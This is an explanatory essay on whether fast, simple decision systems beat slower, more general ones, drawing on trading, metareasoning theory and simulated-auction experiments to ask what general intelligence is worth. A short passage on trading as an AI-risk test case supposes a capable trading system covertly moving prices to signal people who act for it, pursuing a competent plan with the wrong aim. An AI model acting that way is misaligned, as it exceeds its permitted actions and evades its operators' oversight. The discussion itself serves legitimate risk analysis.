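# Fast simple systems against slower, smarter ones: who wins, and what general intelligence is worth

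## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI risk?

A decision system is anything that turns observations into actions, such as a rule, a program, an animal, a person or a firm. Decision systems compete in markets, games, nature and war. Some act almost at once on a simple rule, while others first gather information and weigh alternatives, which takes longer but usually leads to a better choice. Which approach wins, and under what conditions, is an old question in economics and biology. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because the answer bears on how much general intelligence is worth, and therefore on how hard companies will push to build it.

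A simple trading program might watch the price of one share on two exchanges. When the share trades at $30 on one and $32 on the other, the program buys at the lower price and sells at the higher within 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). This is arbitrage, the practice of buying and selling an asset at the same moment to profit from a price difference. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, uses the same prices to explain it. A slower, smarter system might read a news report about the company, reason for twenty seconds about what the report means for future profits, and then place an order. It takes two million times as long as the first program, but it can act on facts that the first program's fixed rule cannot take into account.

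Real finance has a similar divide. An interview in the technology magazine Logic distinguishes split-second automated trading from investment, where newer methods use models that learn from company accounts, macroeconomic data, price histories and satellite images. Traders call the first kind high-frequency trading, and its profits depend on reacting within milliseconds or less.

### Latency, decision quality and generality

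"Fast and simple against slow and smart" sounds like a single contrast, but it runs together three properties that can vary separately.

Latency is the time between observing a situation and acting on it. Decision quality is how good the chosen action would be if nothing changed while the system was choosing. This excludes the effects of delay, so an excellent order that reaches the exchange after the price has moved is still a high-quality decision, even though it loses money. Generality is the range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, that one system can handle. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks, while a general system handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each.

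Speed, quality and generality are separate properties of a system. A chess engine can find moves in a second that a grandmaster would miss in an hour, but it can only play chess. A person is slow but general, able to drive a van, dispute a bill and learn a new card game in an evening. A numerical weather model runs for a long time on a supercomputer and produces far better forecasts than any quick rule of thumb, but it is as narrow as the chess engine, so a slow system that produces good results isn't necessarily general. A person answering questions off the top of their head is fast and can cover many subjects, but the answers may be poor.

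A system usually performs better when it has more time. A chess engine, for example, plays better with a minute per move than with a second. But a slower system can still lose to a different, faster one. The engine with one second per move still beats a grandmaster with an hour. Extra time helps only when the system uses it for something useful.

The two traders in the opening example differ in all three respects, so if the slower one earned more, an observer could not tell whether the profit came from better judgment about this share or from the ability to deal with any news story. A narrow program that only sorts headlines into good and bad for the share price might have done as well. Evidence that deliberation helps is therefore not evidence that generality helps, though people often confuse the two in arguments about AI. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), a set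 of slides for a colloquium on AI safety, lists speed and skill as separate ingredients of algorithmic trading (trading in which programs decide on the orders). One ingredient is fast computing and communication, and another is clever strategies and a detailed understanding of how exchanges work.

A task is latency-sensitive if a good action loses value when it comes late. Braking for a child is much more latency-sensitive than drafting a will. The extreme case is a race, in which the first to act takes the whole gain. Trading on the $2 gap between the exchanges is close to a race, because the first program to trade on the gap closes it. A financial panic is less extreme. The first institution to sell gets the best price, later ones get less, and the last may go bankrupt. An institution that sells second still gets something, so a better decision about what to sell can partly make up for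 the delay, which it can't do in a pure race.

### What it means to outcompete

The word "outcompete" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a system can succeed in one of them while failing in another.

One way to win is to outscore another system in a head-to-head contest under agreed rules, as when a chess engine plays a champion. The result depends heavily on the rules, and most of all on the time limit. The same two players may finish in a different order if each has a day per move rather than a tenth of a second.

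Another is surviving in a population, where many systems draw on the same resources and only those that gain enough persist. Agustin Lebron, a former trader at Jane Street, regards financial markets as the most competitive Darwinian environment on Earth, according to *Your Book Review*, an essay on his book *The Laws of Trading*. A system can survive without beating any particular rival. A pension fund that loses every race to faster traders can still prosper for decades, because it loses only a little to them on each order and holds its shares for years. Success also depends on which other systems are in the population. One arbitrage program may profit well from price gaps, but fifty copies of it will close those gaps by competing for them.

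In the remaining, commercial sense, the winner is the system that buyers choose. Buyers care about price, reliability, ease of use and who is liable when something goes wrong, so they may well pick a system that would lose a contest. A shop that needs to add up invoices buys accounting software rather than hiring a mathematician. Chess is the reverse case, because people still pay to watch humans play even though engines have beaten every human champion. A general system might lose to a specialist at each of forty jobs and still be chosen, because the customer would rather run one system than forty.

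This commercial meaning is probably the most important one for the economic value of general intelligence, since companies build what they expect to sell or use at a profit. But much of the available evidence is about contests, and a contest result supports a claim about sales only when combined with an argument about what customers want.

### Why risk analysts care

The most serious scenarios in the literature on AI risk involve general systems that could plan across many domains and cope with unforeseen obstacles. Companies have less reason to build such systems if simple, narrow ones win in the profitable markets. If general systems win, companies have a strong reason to build and deploy them, even when they believe the systems are dangerous, because each company expects a rival to go ahead. Some writers also ask whether the winner's lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, the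 philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, but the argument from competition does not depend on this.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how such pressure can work without anyone intending the result. It gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant, where the people in front choose the path and the rest follow, whoever happens to be in front. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of going with them. The essay suggests that some processes leading to an AI catastrophe may work the same way, so that changing one AI system or one company would be harder than changing what all of them do. The analogy proves nothing about AI companies, but it points to the key question of whether general systems really do outcompete the alternatives.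 If they do, a careful firm that holds back mostly loses its customers to the others.

Finance offers some support for the idea that firms accept known dangers for a competitive gain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, an undated profile, says that automated algorithms manage over half of US equity trading. It warns that a small glitch could cost investors billions of dollars, and describes accepting that risk as a simple choice for firms. Trading firms already let programs commit enormous sums, and they would miss trades that happen in milliseconds if a person had to approve each step. This is awkward for the common argument that people in cautious industries, who answer personally for losses, will let AI recommend but never act. Trading is a narrow domain, though, and hospitals or ministries may not tolerate what trading firms do.

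A world in which simple systems win is not necessarily safe. The Future of Life Institute recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software. That is roughly $163,000 a second, or about $3.3 million in the twenty seconds that the reasoning system in the opening example takes to reach a decision. Nothing in the episode required general intelligence. Lawrence Pingree, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said afterwards that "computers do what they're told", including when the instruction is wrong. Programs that all rush to sell in a downturn could likewise compress a crisis of days or weeks into minutes or hours. Fast, narrow systems reduce the danger from capable machines with plans of their own, but they can still cause very quick accidents.

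### Algorithmic trading as a test case

In 2018, people interested in AI risk began discussing algorithmic trading online as a test case. The usual example of a dangerous AI was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. Nobody thought it was realistic. The proposal was to look for an application that would plausibly use the most advanced AI available and be especially prone to failure, partly because policymakers might learn more from a realistic example than from an imaginary one. Trading seemed to meet both criteria.

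There were independent grounds for the choice. Wellman had already described finance as a critical and potentially fragile sector that runs on beliefs and expectations and already contains a great deal of AI. He had also noted that trading firms keep their specific methods highly secret, which matters for risk because outsiders cannot easily see how capable or erratic a firm's system has become. Later, in *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech of May 2024, Jonathan Hall applied the paperclip example to "deep trading agents", which are trading programs based on deep neural networks. He also cited a well-known finding that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny movement in market prices, by bad luck or by malice, could similarly flip a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell". He was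 describing risks from future uses of the technology, not from the market of the day. Goldstein (2026), in remarks for the European Central Bank's annual forum, treats trading as a leading example of AI's ability to make decisions on its own, which sets it apart from earlier financial technology.

One objection to the 2018 proposal was that high-frequency traders had too little time per decision to use heavy machine learning (large learned models that need a lot of computation for each answer) and were unlikely to use it soon. Slower trading would give a more intelligent machine time to think, but the machine would then compete with professional human investors, who are imperfect but still among the best forecasters anywhere. The first part of the objection depends partly on hardware, so it weakens as computation gets faster. An immediate reply was that a slower machine-learning system could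 run in the background and adjust the settings of the fast trading program, or design that program from scratch.

Another participant gave the example of Bitcoin, a very simple system whose intelligence comes entirely from outside. The digital currency runs on fixed rules and cannot reason, but it pays people called miners to run the computers that maintain its records. Those payments led engineers to design specialised chips, so the system obtained sophisticated engineering by offering money for it. Some speculated that such a system might keep growing until miners bought weapons to defend the network. A sceptic replied that the supply of bitcoins is finite, so miners will eventually earn only what users will pay for transactions. But a rival currency can be designed without a supply limit.

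The objection most relevant to generality is that trading limits how much a system can earn by being smarter. A person can usually make the most money by founding a company around an important new product, but a trading system can only buy and sell. Better knowledge of the world improves its orders, with diminishing returns. Only with far more knowledge could it get around this restriction, for instance by deliberately moving a share price to communicate with people who can act on its behalf. Long before that point, a firm that wanted larger profits would do better to build a system with a wider range of actions. If this is right, trading is a weak test of what general intelligence is worth, because it leaves out the activities where breadth should pay most. However, the argument assumes that trading firms use their systems only to place orders, and a firm with a very capable system would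 have an obvious motive to use it for other work.

People also disagree about whether ordinary business caution would catch a dangerous trading system in time. A firm can cap its everyday losses by letting the system control only a fraction of its fund. Some argue that, as a result, spending more on safety might never raise the firm's profits, short of a catastrophe. Critics answer that a trading program is very unlikely to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the catastrophe scenario requires both a nearly all-knowing machine and developers who badly misjudge what they have built. Who is right depends largely on whether a capable system would first fail in small ways that lose the firm a noticeable amount of money. Knight's software failed visibly and lost a lot of money, but it was carrying out a faulty instruction, which is much easier to notice than a competent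 plan with the wrong aim.

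## When does a slower, better decision beat a faster, worse one?

Some tasks are far more latency-sensitive than others, and Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference in two formulas. They studied large language models (the programs behind chatbots) as traders in a simulated market and as players of a fighting game. Suppose a system observes a situation at time t, spends a time Δ deciding, and then acts. For a task in which the world stands still, the total reward is

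r = Σ R(a | c)

Here a is the action, c is the information the system has when it starts to decide, R is the scoring rule, and Σ adds up the scores of all the actions. For a task in which the world keeps moving, the reward is

r = Σ R(a | E(t + Δ))

where E(t + Δ) is the state of the world when the action lands. The same action can score well after half a second and badly after twenty.

### A break-even formula

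The second formula leaves open how quickly the score falls with delay. Numbers require a further assumption, and the simple case that follows is the text's own, not Kang and colleagues'. It assumes that an opportunity loses the same proportion of its value every second:

value = quality × exp(−λ × latency)

Quality here means the share of the opportunity, from 0 to 1, that a system would collect with no delay. The decay rate λ (lambda) measures how fast the opportunity loses value. The half-life, ln 2 / λ, is a more intuitive measure. It is the time the opportunity takes to lose half its value.

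The slow system wins when its value is the larger:

q_slow × exp(−λ × L_slow) > q_fast × exp(−λ × L_fast)

where q is quality and L is latency. Collecting the qualities on one side and taking logarithms gives

ln(q_slow / q_fast) > λ × (L_slow − L_fast)

The left side is the advantage in quality, and the right side is the loss from the extra wait. Suppose the slow system has a quality of 0.95 and takes 19 seconds, while the fast one has a quality of 0.6 and takes half a second. The left side is then ln(0.95 / 0.6), or about 0.46, and the difference in latency is 18.5 seconds. The two systems do equally well when λ is about 0.025 per second, a half-life of about 28 seconds.

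| Half-life of the opportunity | Value to the fast system | Value to the slow system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 10 seconds | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 28 seconds | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 minute | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1 hour | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The condition depends on the logarithm of quality but directly on latency, so a slow system that is already good usually gains more from becoming faster than from becoming better. Perfect decisions would lower the break-even half-life only from 28 seconds to 25, but halving the slow system's latency would lower it to about 14. If the fast system's quality rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the slow system would need opportunities with a half-life of nearly four minutes to break even.

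The exact shape of the decay matters less than one might expect, unless there is a hard deadline. In Kang and colleagues' simulated exchange, the trading advantage shrinks linearly as responses get slower. With linear decay and the same two systems, the slow one wins if the opportunity lasts longer than about 51 seconds, which means it loses half its value in about 25. With a hard deadline, the opportunity keeps its full value until the deadline and is worth nothing afterward. The slow system gets its full 0.95 if the deadline comes at 20 seconds and nothing if it comes at 18.

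The formula also assumes that a poor decision earns little but does no harm, which is often false. Suppose quality is the chance of being right, and each mistake loses one and a half times what a success earns. The fast system then breaks even on average, however quickly it acts, while the slow one earns an average of 0.875 times the value of a success on each decision it makes in time.

### Races

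In the cases so far, neither system's gains have reduced the other's. The break-even formula doesn't apply to a race, because the winner takes everything.

Suppose there are 100 equally valuable opportunities. A fast program has a rule that fits 60 of them, and it takes all 60 before the slow system reaches a decision. Alone, the slow system would have decided correctly in 95 of the 100 cases. Its five mistakes all fall among the 40 harder cases that remain, so it gets 35. The fast program wins 60 to 35, even though the slow system can decide more cases correctly.

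The slow system can come out ahead only if the opportunities the rule misses are each worth more than 60/35, or about 1.7, times as much as the ones it catches. Perfect judgment would lower this figure only to 1.5. Cutting the slow system's latency from 19 seconds to one second would make no difference, since it would still arrive second. Every second saved has some value in the gradual case, but in a race saving time helps only if it changes the order of arrival.

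So the outcome depends on what simple rules miss. There is some reason to expect the missed cases to be valuable, because many programs compete for simple price gaps, while fewer rivals can work out what an unusual court ruling means for a company. But a case may also be left over because there was never much money in it. Finding out how much the races in real markets pay requires measurement.

Two changes to the example would leave the slow system with fewer opportunities. First, another narrow program might have a rule that fits 20 of the remaining 40 cases, leaving the slow system at most 20. Several narrow rules can together leave a broader system with little or nothing to do, even if each rule covers few cases. Second, the fast program might act on all 100 opportunities, including the 40 it gets wrong. If a bad attempt still uses up the opportunity, the slow system gets nothing.

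### Repeated decisions

A fast system also has an advantage when decisions come one after another, because it can make more of them. With unlimited opportunities, the fast system above makes 7,200 decisions an hour and the slow one about 189. Multiplying by quality gives 4,320 units of value for the fast system and 180 for the slow one, or 24 times as much.

Opportunities are rarely unlimited, though. If one arrives every 30 seconds and waits to be dealt with, both systems can handle all 120 in an hour, and the slow one wins by 114 to 72. The two systems tie when opportunities arrive about every 12 seconds, because the slow one then has to skip more than a third of them, which cancels its advantage in quality.

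An owner can get around this limit by running several copies of the slow system at once. In the unlimited case, 24 copies would match the fast system's hourly output, and the choice would then depend on what each copy costs to run, not on latency. But copies do not help in a race, because all 24 would arrive late.

A fast system can also make several attempts at a single problem, provided that it can check each answer and that failed attempts do little harm. If each guess has an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one of four will be right about 97% of the time. Four guesses take two seconds, while the slow system takes 19 seconds to reach 95%. Guessing a forgotten password on one's own laptop roughly fits these conditions, but surgery doesn't, because a failed attempt changes the patient. Independence is also a strong assumption, since a simple rule that gets a situation wrong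 once will probably get it wrong again.

### The value of computation

The examples above fix each system's thinking time in advance. A better system would decide case by case whether further thought was worth the wait. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this idea its standard form, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for the computations involved. A system should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

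A trader is considering a purchase with an 80% chance of earning $200 and a 20% chance of losing $300, for an average profit of $100. Reading a company filing would reveal which outcome to expect, so she could skip the purchase in the bad case and raise her average profit to $160 before costs. The filing is worth that extra $60 only because it could change her decision. If delay costs her $2 a second, the filing is worth reading if it takes 10 seconds and costs her $20, but she should buy at once if it would take 40 seconds and cost her $80.

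Doctors face the same trade-off. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the example of MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infectious diseases. If a specimen took 48 hours to test conclusively, MYCIN could not decide sooner. Yet a physician often has to treat the patient based on early signs of bacterial growth. MYCIN's answer might be more accurate, but the program could not weigh that accuracy against the danger of waiting.

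The principle also helps a program make better use of a given amount of time. Russell and Wefald tested it on the board game Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Their program chose which lines of play to examine by estimating how much each step would improve the final move. It comfortably beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines that cannot affect the result. Both programs judged positions the same way, and the winner examined significantly fewer of them, so a better decision does not always need more computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models, whose reasoning takes time and computing power.

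Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved a limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile in *Selecting Computations*. The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the value lost to each computation. Perfect information means knowing exactly how good every option is. If a quick guess is worth 0.6, a perfectly informed choice is worth 1, and each computation reduces the value by 0.01, then the best policy performs at most 40 computations on average. The limit is low when the stakes are small or delay does a lot of harm, however good the reasoning is.

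This limit applies to the average, and individual cases can exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option with a 50% chance of success and another whose chance is either one third or two thirds. The system can run simulations to find out which. If successes and failures stay roughly equal, each new simulation is still worth the small amount of computation it takes, so the system may rationally use more computation in total than the decision was worth at the outset. It can't recover the computation it has already used, so it only has to consider whether the next simulation is worth running.

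The value of a computation is harder to work out than its definition suggests. A common shortcut is to value each step as though it were the last. Hay and colleagues point out that this tends to end deliberation too early, because changing one's mind often takes several steps. A chess player might need to see five moves ahead before a sacrifice looks good, and no single step of that search would seem worth taking. A full calculation would avoid the error but takes time, sometimes more than solving the original problem.

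### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by asking which program a designer should install, so the system need not work out how long it should think about each decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program performs at least as well, on average over the environments it will face, as any other program its machine can run. Perfect rationality, the usual ideal, ignores the time that choosing takes. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

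On this definition, no program is best in general, because a faster computer or a later deadline can change which one is optimal. Russell and Subramanian prove this in detail for simple systems that choose among decision procedures, each with a known quality and running time. With a known deadline, the best choice is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the decision's value by a fixed amount, the best choice is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs. In the break-even example, the slower system wins as long as each second of delay takes away less than about 2% of the opportunity's full value.

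Often nobody knows when the deadline will come. If an opportunity is equally likely to vanish in any second, a single procedure is worth its quality multiplied by exp(−βt), where t is its running time and β is the rate at which opportunities vanish. This is the break-even formula with β in place of λ, so the formula covers both opportunities that fade gradually and ones that keep their full value until they vanish.

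With a random deadline, however, a sequence of procedures can beat any single one. The system runs the fast procedure first, keeps its answer, and starts the slow one. If the deadline arrives before the slow procedure finishes, the system acts on the fast answer. At the break-even half-life of 28 seconds, the fast and slow procedures are each worth about 0.59 alone. Run in sequence, they are worth about 0.81, even though the slow procedure starts half a second later.

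Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences on a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the address on each letter before the next one arrived. They had 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones read more accurately. In this simulation, the best sequence of quick and careful networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at six letters a minute, the most productive rate, with no extra computing power. It also coped better when the gaps between letters varied a lot.

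The arrangement depends on a warning, which the mail sorter gets when the next letter arrives, just in time to act on its best answer so far. Without a warning, the system has to decide when to stop without knowing how much time is left. Russell and Subramanian compare this to a researcher who can publish a paper now or improve it and risk being scooped, and they leave the case unsolved. Trading races are often like this, because somebody else's trade ends the opportunity.

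A faster machine can make up for not knowing the deadline in advance. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline, provided it gets a suitable signal for when to stop.

### Tileworld

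These theorems assume that the designer knows the quality and running time of each procedure. Experiments in Tileworld, a simulated environment, tested the balance between thinking and acting in a less predictable world. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a grid on which an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as the agent works, so a hole may vanish while the agent is still planning a route to it. The experimenter can vary how quickly the world changes, how much the holes differ in value and difficulty, and how the agent controls its own reasoning.

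The experiments tested a strategy called commitment. A committed agent sticks to its current plan and saves time by ignoring most new options, while an uncommitted one stops to reconsider whenever something changes. The early version of Tileworld turned out to be too simple to test the value of deliberation properly, because the agent could only fill holes and earned the same points for a hole however it filled it.

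In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld and varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how committed agents were to their plans. Bold agents finished each plan before considering another, while cautious agents reconsidered constantly. Boldness worked well when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time. Caution did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because cautious agents could abandon hopeless plans sooner.

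Pollack later repeated the work in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer Tileworld where agents also needed fuel and earned more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination. More committed agents generally scored higher, but the gap between the most and least committed was modest. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank, and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings.

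Pollack explains the pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world there is enough time to reconsider, so thinking less helps little. As the world speeds up, wasted thought does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity. At the highest speed both agents failed at nearly everything. The break-even formula produces a similar peak. With the latencies used above, the fast system's lead over the slow one is greatest at a half-life of about three seconds and shrinks at shorter half-lives, because even half a second is then too long.

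In worlds that change very fast, Kinny and Georgeff found an advantage for caution, but Pollack found none. Their environments and agents differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they do suggest that a fast-changing world does not always favour less thought. If thinking takes little time and plans go out of date quickly, reconsidering can be the better use of time.

### Why simple rules can win without a clock

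All of this assumes that the slower method would make the better decision if nothing changed while it was deciding. But a complicated method may take longer and still give worse answers, usually because it has too little data.

The cause is overfitting. A model with many adjustable parts can fit the accidents in its data along with the real pattern. For example, a wavy curve can pass exactly through ten scattered points but miss the eleventh badly, where a straight line would have come close. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error from a model that is too simple, and variance, the error from estimates that would change a lot with a different sample. More data reduces variance, which tends to help complicated models catch up with simple ones.

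The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known advocate of simple rules, which he calls fast and frugal heuristics. The online essay *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* summarises his 1996 paper with Daniel Goldstein, in which they tested a rule called Take the Best on the question of which of two cities is larger. A person using the rule who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. Otherwise they check clues from most to least reliable, such as whether a city has its own football team, and decide by the first clue that separates the two, ignoring everything else.

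Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated 500 people with varying knowledge of 83 cities (3,403 possible pairs). They compared Take the Best with five methods that combine many clues, including multiple regression, a standard statistical technique for weighting them. Take the Best looked up far fewer facts and tied for first place, with 65.8% of its answers correct. A variant that checked clues in random order got 64.5% correct. That small drop suggests that a more sophisticated method could add little accuracy on this task.

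One reader of the essay objected that a contest like this is easy to rig, and asked for a representative sample of problems. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) came closer to that by using 20 different prediction problems. Multiple regression beat Take the Best by 77% to 75% on the data used to set the regression's weights, but Take the Best won by 71% to 68% on new data, as overfitting would produce. But someone has to learn which clues are most reliable before anyone can use Take the Best, so some of the thinking is done beforehand.

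The best-known example in finance is the equal-weight portfolio, which divides money equally among the available assets. Under standard portfolio theory, the weights depend on each asset's expected return, its volatility and how it moves with the others. For 25 assets, that means estimating 350 numbers, while the equal-weight rule requires no estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal-weight rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. Each month, they estimated every model from past monthly returns and recorded how its portfolio did the following month. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights on return relative to risk. They calculated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do so with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically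 use five or ten years of data.

Several replies dispute how far this result extends. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames optimisation's poor results on estimating expected returns from short recent samples. With longer samples or plausible rough assumptions, optimised portfolios usually won. *It's All in the Timing* (Kirby and Ostdiek, 2012) argues that the original tests favoured equal weights by focusing on optimised portfolios with extreme trading and large estimation errors. Its own methods trade less and beat equal weights even after high transaction costs. *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011) improved on the equal-weight rule by mixing equal weights with an optimised portfolio.

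The replies show that optimisation can help, but mostly when the investor relies less on noisy estimates of returns. So the equal-weight result is weak evidence against intelligence itself. A capable investor can notice that ten years of data cannot support 350 estimates, use equal weights, and switch to a more elaborate method when better data arrive. The extra thought is worthwhile only if the improvement over the simple rule is worth more than the time and money spent on it.

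## What happens when simple and sophisticated trading programs compete in simulated markets?

Simulated markets are convenient for testing speed against decision quality because researchers can run the same contest thousands of times and change one thing at a time. They have compared trading programs this way since the 1990s, and for most of that period the more sophisticated programs won. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Bristol found that some of these results depended on simulators in which programs took no time to compute their decisions.

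### The continuous double auction

Most of these contests use the continuous double auction, the format used by the world's major stock exchanges. At any time, a buyer can announce a bid (a price they will pay) and a seller can announce an ask (a price they will accept). The exchange lists the waiting offers in an order book, with the best prices first. Suppose the best bid is $0.97 and the best ask is $0.99. A new bid of $0.98 joins the book and waits, while a bid of $0.99 or more crosses the spread (the gap between the two best prices) and trades immediately with the waiting ask. The trade happens at the price already in the book, so a buyer who bids $1.20 pays only $0.99.

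The economist Vernon Smith published the standard experimental design in 1962, using students as traders. The experimenter gives each buyer a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, which stand in for a client's instructions. A trader's profit is the difference between this limit and the price of the trade, so a buyer with a limit of $1.20 who pays $0.99 earns $0.21. A trader who makes no deal earns nothing, so everyone has to weigh the chance of a better price against the risk of not trading. Together the limits determine an equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Trading prices in Smith's experiments quickly settled near it, although none of the students knew what it was.

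### From random quotes to the best published program

*Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) traces a series of programs that researchers built for this auction. Gode and Sunder published ZIC (Zero Intelligence Constrained) in 1993. A ZIC buyer quotes a random price between zero and its limit, so it never makes a loss, and it ignores everything else in the market. Markets full of ZIC traders still settled near the equilibrium price, much as Smith's students had, which suggests that the auction's rules account for much of the convergence. Dave Cliff later showed that ZIC markets don't settle there when supply and demand respond very differently to price.

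Cliff's own program, ZIP (Zero Intelligence Plus), came out of Hewlett-Packard in 1997. It adjusts its profit margin in response to the quotes and trades it observes. A ZIP buyer with a limit of $1.20 and a margin of 10% bids $1.08, and it narrows the margin if somebody outbids it. GDX, which IBM researchers published in 2002, estimates from past quotes how likely each possible price is to be accepted, then uses dynamic programming, a method for optimising a sequence of decisions, to pick the quote with the highest expected profit over time. AA (Adaptive-Aggressive), from Vytelingum's 2006 doctoral thesis, estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades. It accepts a small margin when its limit makes a trade difficult and seeks a larger one when a trade should be easy.

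Each new program beat its predecessors in published tests, and researchers came to accept the ranking AA > GDX > ZIP > ZIC.

In 2001, an IBM team reported that two adaptive programs, ZIP and a forerunner of GDX, also earned more than human traders in the same auction. *Fools Rush In* (Hanifan and Cartlidge, 2019) says the team had slowed its programs to roughly human reaction times. The fast versions waited about a second between actions, and the slow ones about five. Their advantage therefore probably came mostly from better pricing rather than speed.

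### A market that keeps moving

The simulators behind the accepted ranking ignored how long each program takes to calculate. This flaw matters little when programs trade against people, but a lot when they trade against each other. Rollins and Cliff (2020) describe it in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, using the example of BSE, a free simulator of the usual kind. BSE picks a trader at random, lets it calculate, processes its order and moves the clock forward by a fixed amount. The clock advances equally whether a program needs a millisecond or ten seconds, and nothing else in the market changes while it calculates.

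Rollins built a new version, TBSE, in which every trader runs on its own thread, a separate stream of computation. The threads get about equal processor time, and the exchange handles orders in the sequence they arrive. A fast program can finish one order and start on the next while a slow one is still working on its first. By the time the slow program finishes, another trader may have taken the deal.

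Rollins and Cliff ran four pairings in both simulators, with an equilibrium price that rose and fell during each session. Each pairing had 9,500 sessions, spread over 19 mixes of the two programs. The program with the higher average profit per trader won the session.

| Pairing | First program's wins, frozen market (BSE) | First program's wins, moving market (TBSE) |
|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 75% | 78% |
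| AA against ZIP | 80% | 46% |
| GDX against ZIC | 58% | 45% |
| GDX against ZIP | 69% | 27% |

Three of the four results reversed, and the ranking became ZIP > AA > ZIC > GDX. GDX, which makes the most elaborate calculations, now lost to ZIC, which generates random quotes with one line of code.

These percentages average over very different mixes of traders. Even in TBSE, AA beat ZIP when only a few traders used AA, but lost its lead once more than half did. Between GDX and ZIC, whichever was rarer won. A firm choosing between these programs would need to know what its rivals were running. Rollins and Cliff doubt that any single program can be dominant in a realistic market.

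### Two trivial strategies

In their follow-up, Cliff and Rollins added two strategies that each need fewer than ten core lines of code. SHVR ("Shaver"), a tongue-in-cheek model of a high-frequency trader, improves on the best price on its own side of the book by one penny, as long as its limit allows. GVWY ("Giveaway") always quotes its own limit price, seemingly leaving itself no profit.

Six programs make 15 pairings. Cliff and Rollins ran each pairing 1,000 times at each of the 19 mixes, in both simulators, with a fixed and then a moving equilibrium price. That came to 1,140,000 sessions.

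When the price was fixed, switching to TBSE reversed only three of the 15 results, and AA beat all five rivals in both simulators. When the price moved, switching reversed seven, which fits the break-even formula.

TBSE with a moving price is the closest of the four conditions to a real market. There GVWY beat GDX by 13,538 sessions to 5,462 and ZIP by 9,835 to 9,165. The margin over ZIP is small, but over 19,000 sessions it is too large to be luck. GVWY lost to AA, as it did in all four conditions. The paper's subtitle, *A Trading Agent with No Intelligence Routinely Outperforms AI-Based Traders*, is true of two of the three adaptive programs.

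Cliff and Rollins attribute GVWY's profits to the rule that an order crossing the spread trades at the price already in the book. A GVWY buyer with a limit of $1.20 bids $1.20, finds an ask waiting at $0.99, and pays $0.99. It makes no profit only when its own quote waits in the book and another trader accepts it. Because it always quotes its limit price, it never misses a profitable offer already in the book. A ZIC buyer in the same position often draws a random bid below $0.99 and misses the trade.

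That explanation has little to do with speed. GVWY had already beaten ZIP in the frozen simulator by a wider margin (11,858 to 7,142 with a moving price). Its success resembles that of Take the Best in the city-size contests, where a crude rule happened to suit the task. The slower program did not always do worse in TBSE, either. With a moving price, GDX beat AA by 10,303 to 8,697 and SHVR by 16,375 to 2,625, after losing heavily to both in BSE. Slow computation cannot explain why GDX improved, so some of the reversals must come from other effects of letting all the programs act at once.

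### Measured reaction times

Hanifan and Cartlidge instead timed the programs over 52 million calls and gave each one turns in proportion to its speed. On average, GVWY took 4.2 microseconds per call, SHVR 6.9, ZIC 7.1, ZIP 8.4 and AA 9.5. The order of turns is random, so a slower program sometimes acts before a faster one.

They first tested how much slower AA could be and still earn more than its rivals. At equal speeds it earned more than each of the other four. It kept its lead over ZIP and GVWY until it was somewhere between 10 and 20 times slower, and over ZIC until it was between 5 and 10 times slower, but it fell behind SHVR before it was twice as slow. AA's better pricing therefore made up for a long delay against three of its rivals, but only a very short one against SHVR, which reacts directly to the latest prices in the book.

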